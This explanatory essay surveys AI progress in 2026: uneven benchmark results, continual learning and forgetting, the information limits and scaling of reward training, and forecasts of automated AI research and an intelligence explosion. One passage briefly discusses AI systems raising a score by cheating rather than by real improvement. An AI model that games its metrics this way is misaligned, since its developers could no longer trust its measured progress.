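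Other programmers may not want a program even if it passes its tests, for example because it is hard to read or repeats code that the project already has. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes to software by whether the project's maintainer would accept them. This standard is harder to meet than automatic tests and closer to what an employer wants. The best score in a comparison that Anthropic published in November was 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

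The Remote Labor Index goes beyond programming. Mazeika and colleagues built it from 240 real freelance projects, including animations, architectural designs and small games. People judge whether a client would accept the agent's work. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files or missing parts. The 2.5% figure is more than a year old, so it is a useful starting point but doesn't describe the agents of late 2026.

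Controlling a body is even further from writing text. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, but with so few episodes its true success rate could be from about 51% to 71%. Unless OpenAI trained the model on similar robots, this is impressive transfer. It is still well short of the model's perfect score in the grid games.

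### Why is the profile so uneven?

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, describes a cycle in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. A new model amazes people, some call it AGI, and after about a month of use it begins to seem dumb. Schulman thinks that models' weakest areas, including their judgment and their ability to check their own work, limit what they can do overall. These weaknesses have at least three explanations.

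**Missing training environments.** Perhaps models are bad at some kinds of work because nobody has built tasks and rewards for that work. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this view, arguing that a reasoning model can automate a field if pretraining covered the subject well and answers can be checked exactly. On this view, the phrase "jagged intelligence" is misleading because models are good at what developers trained them to do.

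If this is right, a weak field should improve soon after developers build environments for it, while similar fields they neglect should stay weak. The lead of mathematics and programming over other work fits this prediction, as does the improvement in Yandex's agents after the team added tool use. OpenAI's 25% for serving code fits less well, because programming has had as much training as any field, and it is fairly easy to measure whether such code works and how fast it runs.

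**Weak generalization.** Reward may teach models habits that are too specific to the tasks they practised. If so, small changes to a task should cause large drops in performance, and extra training should help mostly with the training tasks. The card game supports this, since the reward-trained model lost much of its skill when three cards changed value. So do Yue and colleagues' results, in which the later part of training helped far more on the training problems than on new ones.

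On the other hand, reward training helped on every changed task in Chu and colleagues' experiment, and the later ARC-AGI-3 scores would be hard to reach without learning new rules quickly. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, who took part in the same discussion as Schulman, considers it possible but unlikely that models will master everything people put into a benchmark and still disappoint in the real world. Millidge's reason is that researchers already see reinforcement learning generalize in practice.

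These two explanations are hard to separate, because training in an environment matters only if skills from other environments do not carry over to it. A developer could separate them by training copies of a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of work and testing each copy on kinds that none of them had trained on. If the score on the untrained work rose towards the score on the trained work as the number of kinds grew, the main problem would have been too few environments. If it stayed flat, more environments would only add separate skills. Yandex's finding about new domains suggests that the score would rise, but it doesn't show how far.

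**Missing memory or context.** A model might have the necessary ability but lack the information. If so, the same model should do much better, with no further training, when it can keep its reasoning or see the relevant documents. A skilled person should also do badly with as little information as the model gets.

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case of missing context, since preserving Astra's reasoning removed nearly all of its errors. Missing context might also explain why METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, since the staff know which evaluations they already have and what went wrong with earlier ones. METR could test this by giving the same instructions to good outside researchers. But missing context is a poor explanation for the trouble with philosophical arguments, because most of what a reader needs is on the page.

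The evidence points to more than one cause. Memory accounts for most of the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores, and the supply of environments probably explains why mathematics and programming came first. Poor judgment on open-ended tasks looks more like weak generalization, though developers also have the worst rewards for those tasks. A better way to separate the causes would be to take tasks that agents fail, add the missing documents, and train the agents only if they still fail.

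### Could training cover everything?

If developers train a model on nearly everything that people do, it may not matter whether its abilities are narrow or general, and the working definition of general intelligence allows for this. "Narrow" is also a relative term. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Patel calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit Patel's videos. Patel also says that it does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did. After a few more improvements of that size, there might be very little that such a system could not do.

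Training on every kind of task is difficult because work has a long tail of rare ones. Suppose there are a million kinds of task, and the second most common comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Training on the 1,000 most common kinds would cover 52% of work, and covering 84% would take 100,000 kinds. If a job consisted of 20 tasks drawn at random, a model with 84% coverage would have trained on all 20 in only 3% of jobs. Agents would do most of the work in almost every job but all of it in very few, which is roughly the bottleneck that Schulman describes.

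Transfer would improve these figures, because a model can often do a rare task that resembles a common one. Cheaper environments would help too. Yandex had models generate working environments, tasks and grading criteria automatically, although it found some broken environments and badly specified tasks in a sample from a related set. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicts that companies will first build environments for work that will earn back the cost, so rare and poorly paid work would come last.

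Patel proposes a way around the long tail. AI research has many measurable results, so a system could become very good at it through narrow training and then invent better learning algorithms. Such algorithms tend to be useful across many fields. For example, researchers designed the transformer, the network behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for images. Patel's proposal still relies on the distinction between narrow and general, because the narrow system would have to invent a learner more general than itself.

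Broad training also can't include tasks that don't exist yet, so an agent would still have to handle those through transfer and by learning while it works.

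## Learning after deployment and the cost of experience

The hypothesis describes a generative model that reinforcement learning continually refines, but most deployed models are not continually refined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After the freeze, the model adapts only through the text it is reading and any saved notes. Its parameters, or weights, change only when the company trains a new version.

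The coding company Cursor has shortened this cycle. Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, told Sequoia Capital that Cursor collects data from users of its Tab model and updates the model in batches. Javed considers this continual learning but thinks it is very inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model one specific thing has to compete with perhaps 100,000 others.

So companies keep using reward to train improved models, usually every few months, but this training does not change the copy already in use at a particular office.

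### Why companies freeze their models

A model could keep training after deployment, but new training tends to damage old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network might have two parameters, with an old task that requires them to add up to 2 and a new task that requires the first to be 0. Suppose both parameters are 1 after the network learns the old task. Training on the new task alone moves the first to 0 and leaves the second at 1, so they no longer add up to 2. The values 0 and 2 would satisfy both tasks, but training on the new examples doesn't change the second parameter. Mixing in old examples, a method called replay, would raise it to 2, but this requires someone to have kept those examples.

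A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated this with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. Although the tasks did not get harder, by the 2,000th the networks did little better, and sometimes worse, than a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

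Reinforcement learning had the same problem. Researchers trained a simulated ant to walk and changed how slippery the floor was every 2 million steps. A standard algorithm did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even on an unchanging floor, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had stopped responding to any input.

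The remedy, which Sutton's group favours, was to reset a few little-used units to random values as training continued. Dohare and colleagues' conclusion that sustained learning requires such a random component looks too strong, because a simple penalty on large weights also kept a network improving for at least 5,000 image tasks. With the ant, though, the penalty alone made the weights so small that the ant could not commit to good behaviour.

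These networks were tiny by current standards. The study needed thousands of times as much computation as training one network, so repeating it with language models was impractical. Pretraining also mixes subjects together rather than presenting them one after another, which may be why language models can keep learning through trillions of tokens. The result is more worrying for an agent that would learn one job after another for years.

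### Continual learning in 2026

Forgetting does affect language models, and *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that it gets worse as they get larger. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained models of up to 12 billion parameters on new text without replaying any old text. Much of the damage was in the numbers a model uses to score each possible next token, specifically the numbers for tokens that were rare in the new text. If an English-speaking model trains on Korean, for example, English words are almost never the correct next token, so training keeps pushing their scores down. A one-line change to the training algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable.

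Replay works well on narrow tasks. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model learned in stages to turn people's requests into settings for a computing platform. Without protection against forgetting, it ended up no better on one series of tasks than a program that copied the answer to the most similar training example. Replay nearly eliminated the forgetting, but the operator had to store old examples, which privacy rules may forbid.

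Some old knowledge becomes wrong, so a model should not aim to remember everything. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one 8-billion-parameter model across several kinds of change.

In one test, a model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then to answer questions about biology. A method that rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared during the biology stage. SDFT, which trains the weights while pulling the model towards its own earlier answers, was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above where they started.

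The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with facts that had not. SDFT did badly, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, apparently because it produced a compromise between old beliefs and new ones. Rewriting the instructions taught the model the most new facts but also lowered its score on the unchanged ones. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the usual reward algorithm, taught it more new facts than any other method that changes weights, without a comparable loss on the unchanged facts.

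The order reversed again when the task was to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. Reward training made the model worse at this. Share price changes over a month are mostly noise, so the reward often reinforced a wrong reading of the report that had led to a correct prediction by chance. SDFT did best on later years.

The last test, which is the most like office work, required an agent to complete a chain of steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. The untrained model never completed a three-step chain. After training to imitate a stronger agent's successes, it completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. That is roughly the decline we would expect if the agent were equally likely to fail at each step.

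Results from one small model that wasn't allowed to reason can't show how the best models of late 2026 would do, but they suggest that "continual learning" covers several problems that need different solutions. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, presented at a 2026 conference, reports similarly sober results on news, software changes and users' personal histories. The systems had to update outdated information, combine new facts with old knowledge and recognize when a fact mattered even though nobody had mentioned it. Both the systems that looked information up and those that trained on it failed in systematic ways.

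### Sutton and Javed's big world

Sutton and Javed think that freezing a model is a mistake in principle. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex minds cannot hold complete models of each other. Every agent therefore has to rely on a rough approximation of the world. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent must keep learning as it moves.

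More artificial training data would not help, in their view, because people have to decide what data to generate. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Experts would have to work out what the right training data looked like before anyone could produce it, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. Javed also describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can't walk at all. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, replacing a way of walking that had worked for decades.

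As part of this argument, Sutton estimates, without having measured it, that language models amount to a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. He means that fluent use of language is an important part of intelligence, but that intelligence also includes learning from experience, forming abstractions and planning with them. He also suggested that nobody in the field has yet learned a model and planned with it, though MuZero had already done both. Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered itself, the kind OaK is meant to learn.

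Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". Each weight would have its own step size, which sets how far one example can move it, and the system would learn these step sizes. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights it should. Random new units would give the network more to learn with. Javed doesn't think anyone can add this to an existing model, because the network must be learning how to learn from the beginning.

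They have not yet shown that the fix works in a large language model. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed concedes that this is impossible with today's memory chips but hopes for it in five to ten years. Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says it needs fundamentally new ideas, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026).

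The big world hypothesis is hard to dispute, but it implies only that something in the agent must keep changing, not necessarily the weights. GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with its weights fixed, by reasoning about what it saw. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave frozen models an external memory that turned each finished task into rules written in plain language. The success rates of Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 rose as the memory filled, but stayed flat without it. Telling the agent only whether it had succeeded was enough to produce some of this improvement. The researchers work for a company that specializes in memory for AI, so they had an interest in the result, but the approach is simple enough for others to check.

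Javed accepts that context can change what a model does, but says the weights must be able to change too. There are practical reasons to agree with him. Someone who hears or reads 150 words a minute for eight hours takes in 72,000 words, or roughly 100,000 tokens. At that rate, a model that can read a million tokens at once would run out of room after two working weeks and have to rely on summaries, which leave things out. Some skills are also hard to put into words, and the patients who relearned to walk could not have done so by taking notes.

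Notes may be enough for much office work, since people doing that work also rely heavily on notes. But Sutton and Javed probably have the better argument about skills that take months of practice.

### Is it pointless to train skills in advance?

Companies now pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this spending makes little sense if general intelligence is close. If models will soon learn on the job, nobody needs to train these skills beforehand, just as people don't practice with every piece of software they might one day use. If models won't soon learn this way, general intelligence is not imminent.

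Patel describes a dinner where a biologist talked about looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every day's work includes many such small tasks. In his view, human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each task.

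One reply is that it's cheaper to teach a skill once than to have every copy learn it. If an environment for Excel costs $1 million and learning Excel on the job costs $10 per customer, training in advance is cheaper with more than 100,000 customers. Patel grants this for common tools. But at the same prices, a procedure that only one laboratory uses would cost $10 to learn on the job and $1 million to train in advance. His argument is therefore much better as a point about what models lack than as evidence of what companies believe, since a company that expected human-like learners in two years could still profit from teaching today's models Excel.

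Others say that the training is a step towards an automated AI researcher, which will then solve continual learning. Patel finds this implausible because the automated researcher would have to discover the algorithm for general intelligence without being able to learn as well as a child. A reader of the essay replies that the systems only need to speed up ordinary research. By this reasoning, if continual learning is 5 to 15 years away at the present pace, automated programming and experiments might bring it within 1 to 3 years.

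The same reader suggests considering a whole company of copies, which together might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job. With 10,000 copies, the company could gather that experience in a tenth of the time, so a skill that takes a person six months would take it 18 days. It could also build its own training environments when it noticed a weakness. The reader admits that this approach fails for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to 1,000 different wars. It also fails for the macrophages, unless thousands of laboratories prepare their slides in the same way.

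### How much can one reward teach?

If an agent is to learn from its own work, it matters how much each piece of experience teaches it. Information theory gives a limit. When an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. With p at 50%, this is 1 bit. With p at 2%, it is 0.14 bits. A success would then be surprising and carry 5.6 bits, but 49 attempts in 50 fail, and a failure that everyone expected carries only 0.03.

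An attempt may also be long, and if it takes 10,000 tokens, the reward provides about one bit for every 70,000 tokens. In pretraining, a single token provides one bit if the model had given it a probability of 50%. The gap grows with the length of the task. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord estimates that for the longest tasks, reward gives about a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computation. He quotes Steve Newman's remark that, for a model trained on month-long projects, one bit a month is a slow way to make progress.

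Yet Beren Millidge points out in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that reward training can improve a model a lot in as few as ten steps, which pretraining could never do. Millidge speculates that this is because the few bits a reward provides are all about whether the model succeeded, while most of what pretraining teaches, such as which of two synonyms a writer happened to choose, is irrelevant to any particular task.

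The base model's knowledge also reduces the number of bits it needs to learn a task. If a model already knows 1,000 ways to approach a problem and one of them works, identifying that one takes only 10 bits. About 70 attempts with a 2% success rate could ideally provide that much information. A network that started from random parameters would first have to learn what the words meant.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, showed how small the necessary change can be. They froze a model with 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes in total), which controlled fixed patterns of change throughout the network. Rewarding correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83%, probably because they had to capture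 the wording of the solutions as well as the method.

Since 208 bits can't contain much mathematics, the model must already have had the ability. That fits the earlier evidence that short reward training on easy problems mostly selects from what a model can already do. Morris and colleagues also mention a suspicion that this family of models was pretrained on similar problems. On six tests that included harder competition problems, training just 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the improvement that came from training all of them.

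The calculation leaves out everything an agent observes besides the reward. A program that fails usually returns an error message, and a colleague who rejects a report may say why. DreamerV3 learns from every image on the screen, and a language model can use an error message as soon as it reads it. These observations matter most when there is a lot to learn. A firm's 300-page manual might contain around 900,000 bits of information. At 0.14 bits each, an agent would need more than 6 million pass-or-fail results to receive as much information as it could get by reading the manual.

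### Does reward training scale?

Pretraining improves fairly predictably as developers add computation. For reward training, the first large public study was by Khatri and colleagues (2025), who used more than 400,000 hours of processor time for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve, which we can write as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

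where R₀ is the score before training, A the ceiling, C the computation used, M the computation that brings half of the possible gain, and B the steepness. Take a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with M at 10,000 hours and B at 1. It reaches 40% after 10,000 hours, 52% after 40,000 and 56% after 90,000. Such a curve lets developers predict a long run from a short one, but it also means that more of the same training eventually buys almost nothing.

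Ord is more pessimistic in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which compares two ways of improving OpenAI's reasoning models: training them longer with rewards and letting them reason longer when they answer. He finds that matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning typically takes 10,000 times as much reward training. The early increases were feasible because companies started with so little. If reward training used 1% as much computation as pretraining, a hundredfold increase would make the two equal. The next hundredfold increase would take as much computation as 100 pretraining runs.

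In the summary of *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord also argues that most of the benefit of reward training comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning, which takes extra computation for every answer. Patel's essay cites another of Ord's estimates, that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in reward training.

A shortage of bits explains these poor returns only if the bits get scarcer as training goes on. This can happen when a model has mastered the problems it can solve and almost never solves the rest. If reward training instead always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining for the same information, each tenfold increase in computation would still bring as much improvement as in pretraining.

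METR's time horizons and the scores on ARC-AGI-3 both rose steeply in 2026, which looks better than Ord's figures would suggest. His estimate could still be right, because companies also improved their base models, algorithms and training tasks, and let models reason for longer. But a forecast based only on the cost of reward training would have been badly wrong. These results are compatible with Khatri and colleagues' ceiling, since a better base model or method can start a new curve with a higher ceiling.

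### How much experience do people and machines need?

Driving is the usual example of how much less practice people need than machines. A journalist at Transformer qualified for a Florida licence after 50 supervised hours and had no accidents in the next 14 years. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, the real miles alone would take about 6.7 million hours, or about 130,000 times the journalist's practice.

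*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that a learner driver has already spent years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Driving lessons are more like the final stage of a model's training. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Counting all of them lowers the ratio of Waymo's experience to the learner's to about 70, although counting simulated driving too would add about 360 for each billion miles. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo because the 200 million miles are the total its cars have driven, including ordinary trips with passengers, rather than the minimum they needed to learn. Learner drivers also don't have to demonstrate safety over millions of miles to get a licence.

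In games, the gap depends on the method. The usual budget for reinforcement learning agents on Atari games is 200 million frames, or about 930 hours of play, so Millidge's figure of millions of hours to learn simple Atari games is far too high. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 practised for about 4,200 times as long as an experienced player takes to find a diamond, but it started with no experience of the game. People lose much of their advantage when they can't use what they already know, as the games with hidden visual clues showed.

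A pretrained model such as GPT-6 Astra can learn a new game with less practice than a typical person, but it has read far more than anyone could. Someone who heard or read 20,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 200 million tokens. Each trillion tokens of pretraining is 5,000 times as much. This count leaves out what people learn from sight and touch, though these alone don't teach skills such as reading a balance sheet.

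Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, doubts that people are better at learning in general. He told the publication Transformer that people may just be better at learning what matters to humans, such as recognizing faces. Those talents don't help an agent that has to predict how a protein folds.

Whether to count pretraining as part of the experience a model needs depends on the question. We should count all of it when asking whether machines have as good a learning algorithm as the brain, and on present evidence they don't. Under the working definition of general intelligence, what matters is how much experience a model needs to learn the next task. A company can pretrain a model once and copy it to millions of users, while every person has to start learning from birth. Copying doesn't help with knowledge that only one firm needs, such as how it approves invoices,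 so an agent has to learn that from about as little experience as a new employee does.

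## What forecasters infer from this evidence

Nobody has released a system that learns a new job from as little experience as an employee does, and forecasters disagree about how soon someone will. Their dates depend on how much research remains and how fast it will go. If the remaining research would take W years at the old pace, and research now goes s times as fast, the wait is

T = W / s

If W is 10, the wait is ten years at the old pace of research, five years at twice that pace, and six months at 20 times that pace. People who doubt one of the hypothesis's assumptions usually expect W to be large. In late 2026, though, much of the argument was about s, the speed of research relative to the old pace, because AI systems had begun to do some of the research themselves.

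### Patel's argument

Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By November he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His argument runs roughly as follows:

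1. AI systems are already excellent at well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check.
2. Much of AI research consists of such problems, because developers can measure whether a change improves a model.
3. Systems that are good at little else will therefore be able to do AI research, and much faster than people.
4. Better learning algorithms usually help with many kinds of task, so what these systems discover will be general.
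5. Their successors will gain the abilities that today's models lack, such as learning on the job.

Patel's main evidence comes from mathematics. He accepts Ord's point that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful questions, but replies that a system solved the Navier–Stokes problem without that ability. He expects the limitation to matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians work on conjectures largely to understand their subject, whereas an AI company is satisfied if a new method makes training more efficient, even if nobody knows why.

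He also thinks that a persistent system with knowledge of many neighbouring fields could make a lot of discoveries. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that somebody could have invented the transformer in 2015, two years before it was published, and several researchers had by then described attention, its central mechanism. This is plausible, but testing an idea in AI research costs far more than checking a proof. If one idea in 1,000 works and each trial uses $10,000 of computation, a discovery costs $10 million on average, while a proof checker can reject 999 bad proofs for almost nothing.

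Patel cites company figures to show that the automation has begun. The heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure how much researchers use AI, and they would have risen even if the extra work had achieved little.

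Patel cites reasoning models to support the claim that the discoveries will be general. Researchers first developed them on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same training method then proved useful in many other fields. Likewise, even a system that can do only AI research might invent an algorithm that learns office work well.

On this route, today's methods only have to produce a good enough AI researcher, not a general system, so the claim about timing could be true even if the claim about scaling were false. The hypothesis would still be open, because an automated researcher might discover that general intelligence needs something besides prediction and reward. A general system built in 2030 would support the hypothesis only if it were still broadly a generative model that learns from reward.

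### Can a computer check progress towards general intelligence?

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard part, which is defining a score that a system can't raise by cheating. Someone has to do this before the system can improve the score, and Wu thinks that turning vague ideas into such scores is most of the work of building AGI.

Patel replied that good scores already exist. One is a model's loss on text it has not seen, which pretraining is meant to reduce and a computer can calculate exactly. He also suggested tests for any kind of system, such as how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. A real advance in learning should improve many scores at once, so it should be hard to confuse with a trick that improves only one.

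Wu also doubted that AI could supply the necessary data. Patel's answer draws on *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which trained small models with combinations of public methods and data from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. According to Patel, the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated better artificial text, which requires expertise only in machine learning.

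But the same study gives Wu some support. Patel and Han could not fairly compare their models by loss on a fixed text, because the models had trained on different data. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, so someone still had to decide what counted as progress. Performance on unfamiliar games is also a doubtful measure of progress, because GPT-6.2 Astra mastered the games in ARC-AGI-3 while agents were still failing at much ordinary work.

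Loss and benchmarks are probably good enough to guide research into better prediction or reasoning. It is much less clear what an automated researcher could measure to find out whether it had made a model better at learning a job over six months. Even with a good measure, a single test would take six months unless the researcher could simulate the job.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in November 2026 because he considers progress in prediction the key to understanding advances in AI. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.70 to 0.68.

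Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for 2022 to early 2026, but less than five months at the faster rate since then.

Such an extrapolation holds only if the recent rate is real and lasts. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it has little test data. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that the sudden fall occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once. If so, the company was catching up, and the fall would be weak evidence that AI had sped up the research or that the new rate will last.

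Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss also doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the company's progress in that period must have come from what it did after pretraining.

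In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate the progress that open-weight reasoning models owe to pretraining from the rest. Among models with equal loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). This suggests that roughly half of the best models' recent progress came from outside pretraining. The estimate fits the hypothesis, which needs both prediction and reward, although the half from outside pretraining also includes gains from letting models reason for longer.

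Two indexes of overall capability stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss did not. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that METR's researchers tentatively explain this by differences in how well models use multiple output tokens. If so, better next-token prediction would not always bring an equal gain on problems that take many tokens to solve.

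### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct way to estimate s is to study a company's research. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

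METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace is now 1.9 times the old one, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

The estimate depends a lot on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

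*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running page of notes, offers a rival explanation in response to METR's assessment. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support, since it finds that progress has been two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for others.

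The timing also fits a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning, because Anthropic's acceleration began in late 2025 and Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026. METR agrees that other causes probably contributed in late 2025, and attributes only the current acceleration mainly to AI. A longer record could help to decide between the two explanations. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep getting faster as the assistants improve, whereas a single delayed benefit from reinforcement learning should leave it at a steady new pace. The second explanation would support the hypothesis in a different way, because it would mean that more reinforcement learning on generative models had doubled the speed of progress at two companies.

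### Will faster research keep getting faster?

Research that goes twice as fast shortens the wait, but it does not have to lead to an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI does more research, more research effort produces better AI, and so on. Suppose each improvement helps the system find another one f times as large. A single unit of improvement then leads to

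1 + f + f² + … = 1 / (1 − f)

units in total. That is 2 units if f is 0.5 and 10 if f is 0.9. If f is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the view that a shortage of computation would prevent any large speed-up, since Anthropic has apparently had one. It does not rule out a shortage that appears later, when thousands of automated researchers are waiting to run experiments on the same chips. Some methods also give large gains only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% in one run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If computation stopped growing, researchers would gain little from such methods. Davidson guesses that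 the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computation does not grow much in that time.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind disagree mainly about this loop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, within three years, better software alone, on a fixed supply of chips, will produce about ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo considers this more likely than not. He also expects present weaknesses, including the need for so much data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI research is automated.

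### Forecasts of different events

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns that "timelines" can refer to very different events, including the arrival of an ability, its effects on the physical world and the point at which people can no longer change course. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from Kokotajlo's group, distinguishes two abilities. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it. Lifland and colleagues expect this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The second, later ability is AI that beats top experts at virtually every task and can automate all white-collar work.

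Surveys cover still other events. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (superforecasters are people with unusually good records of prediction). In a survey published in March 2025 in its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked AI researchers whether scaling up the approaches of the time would produce AGI, but not when AGI would arrive.

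| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion makes AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
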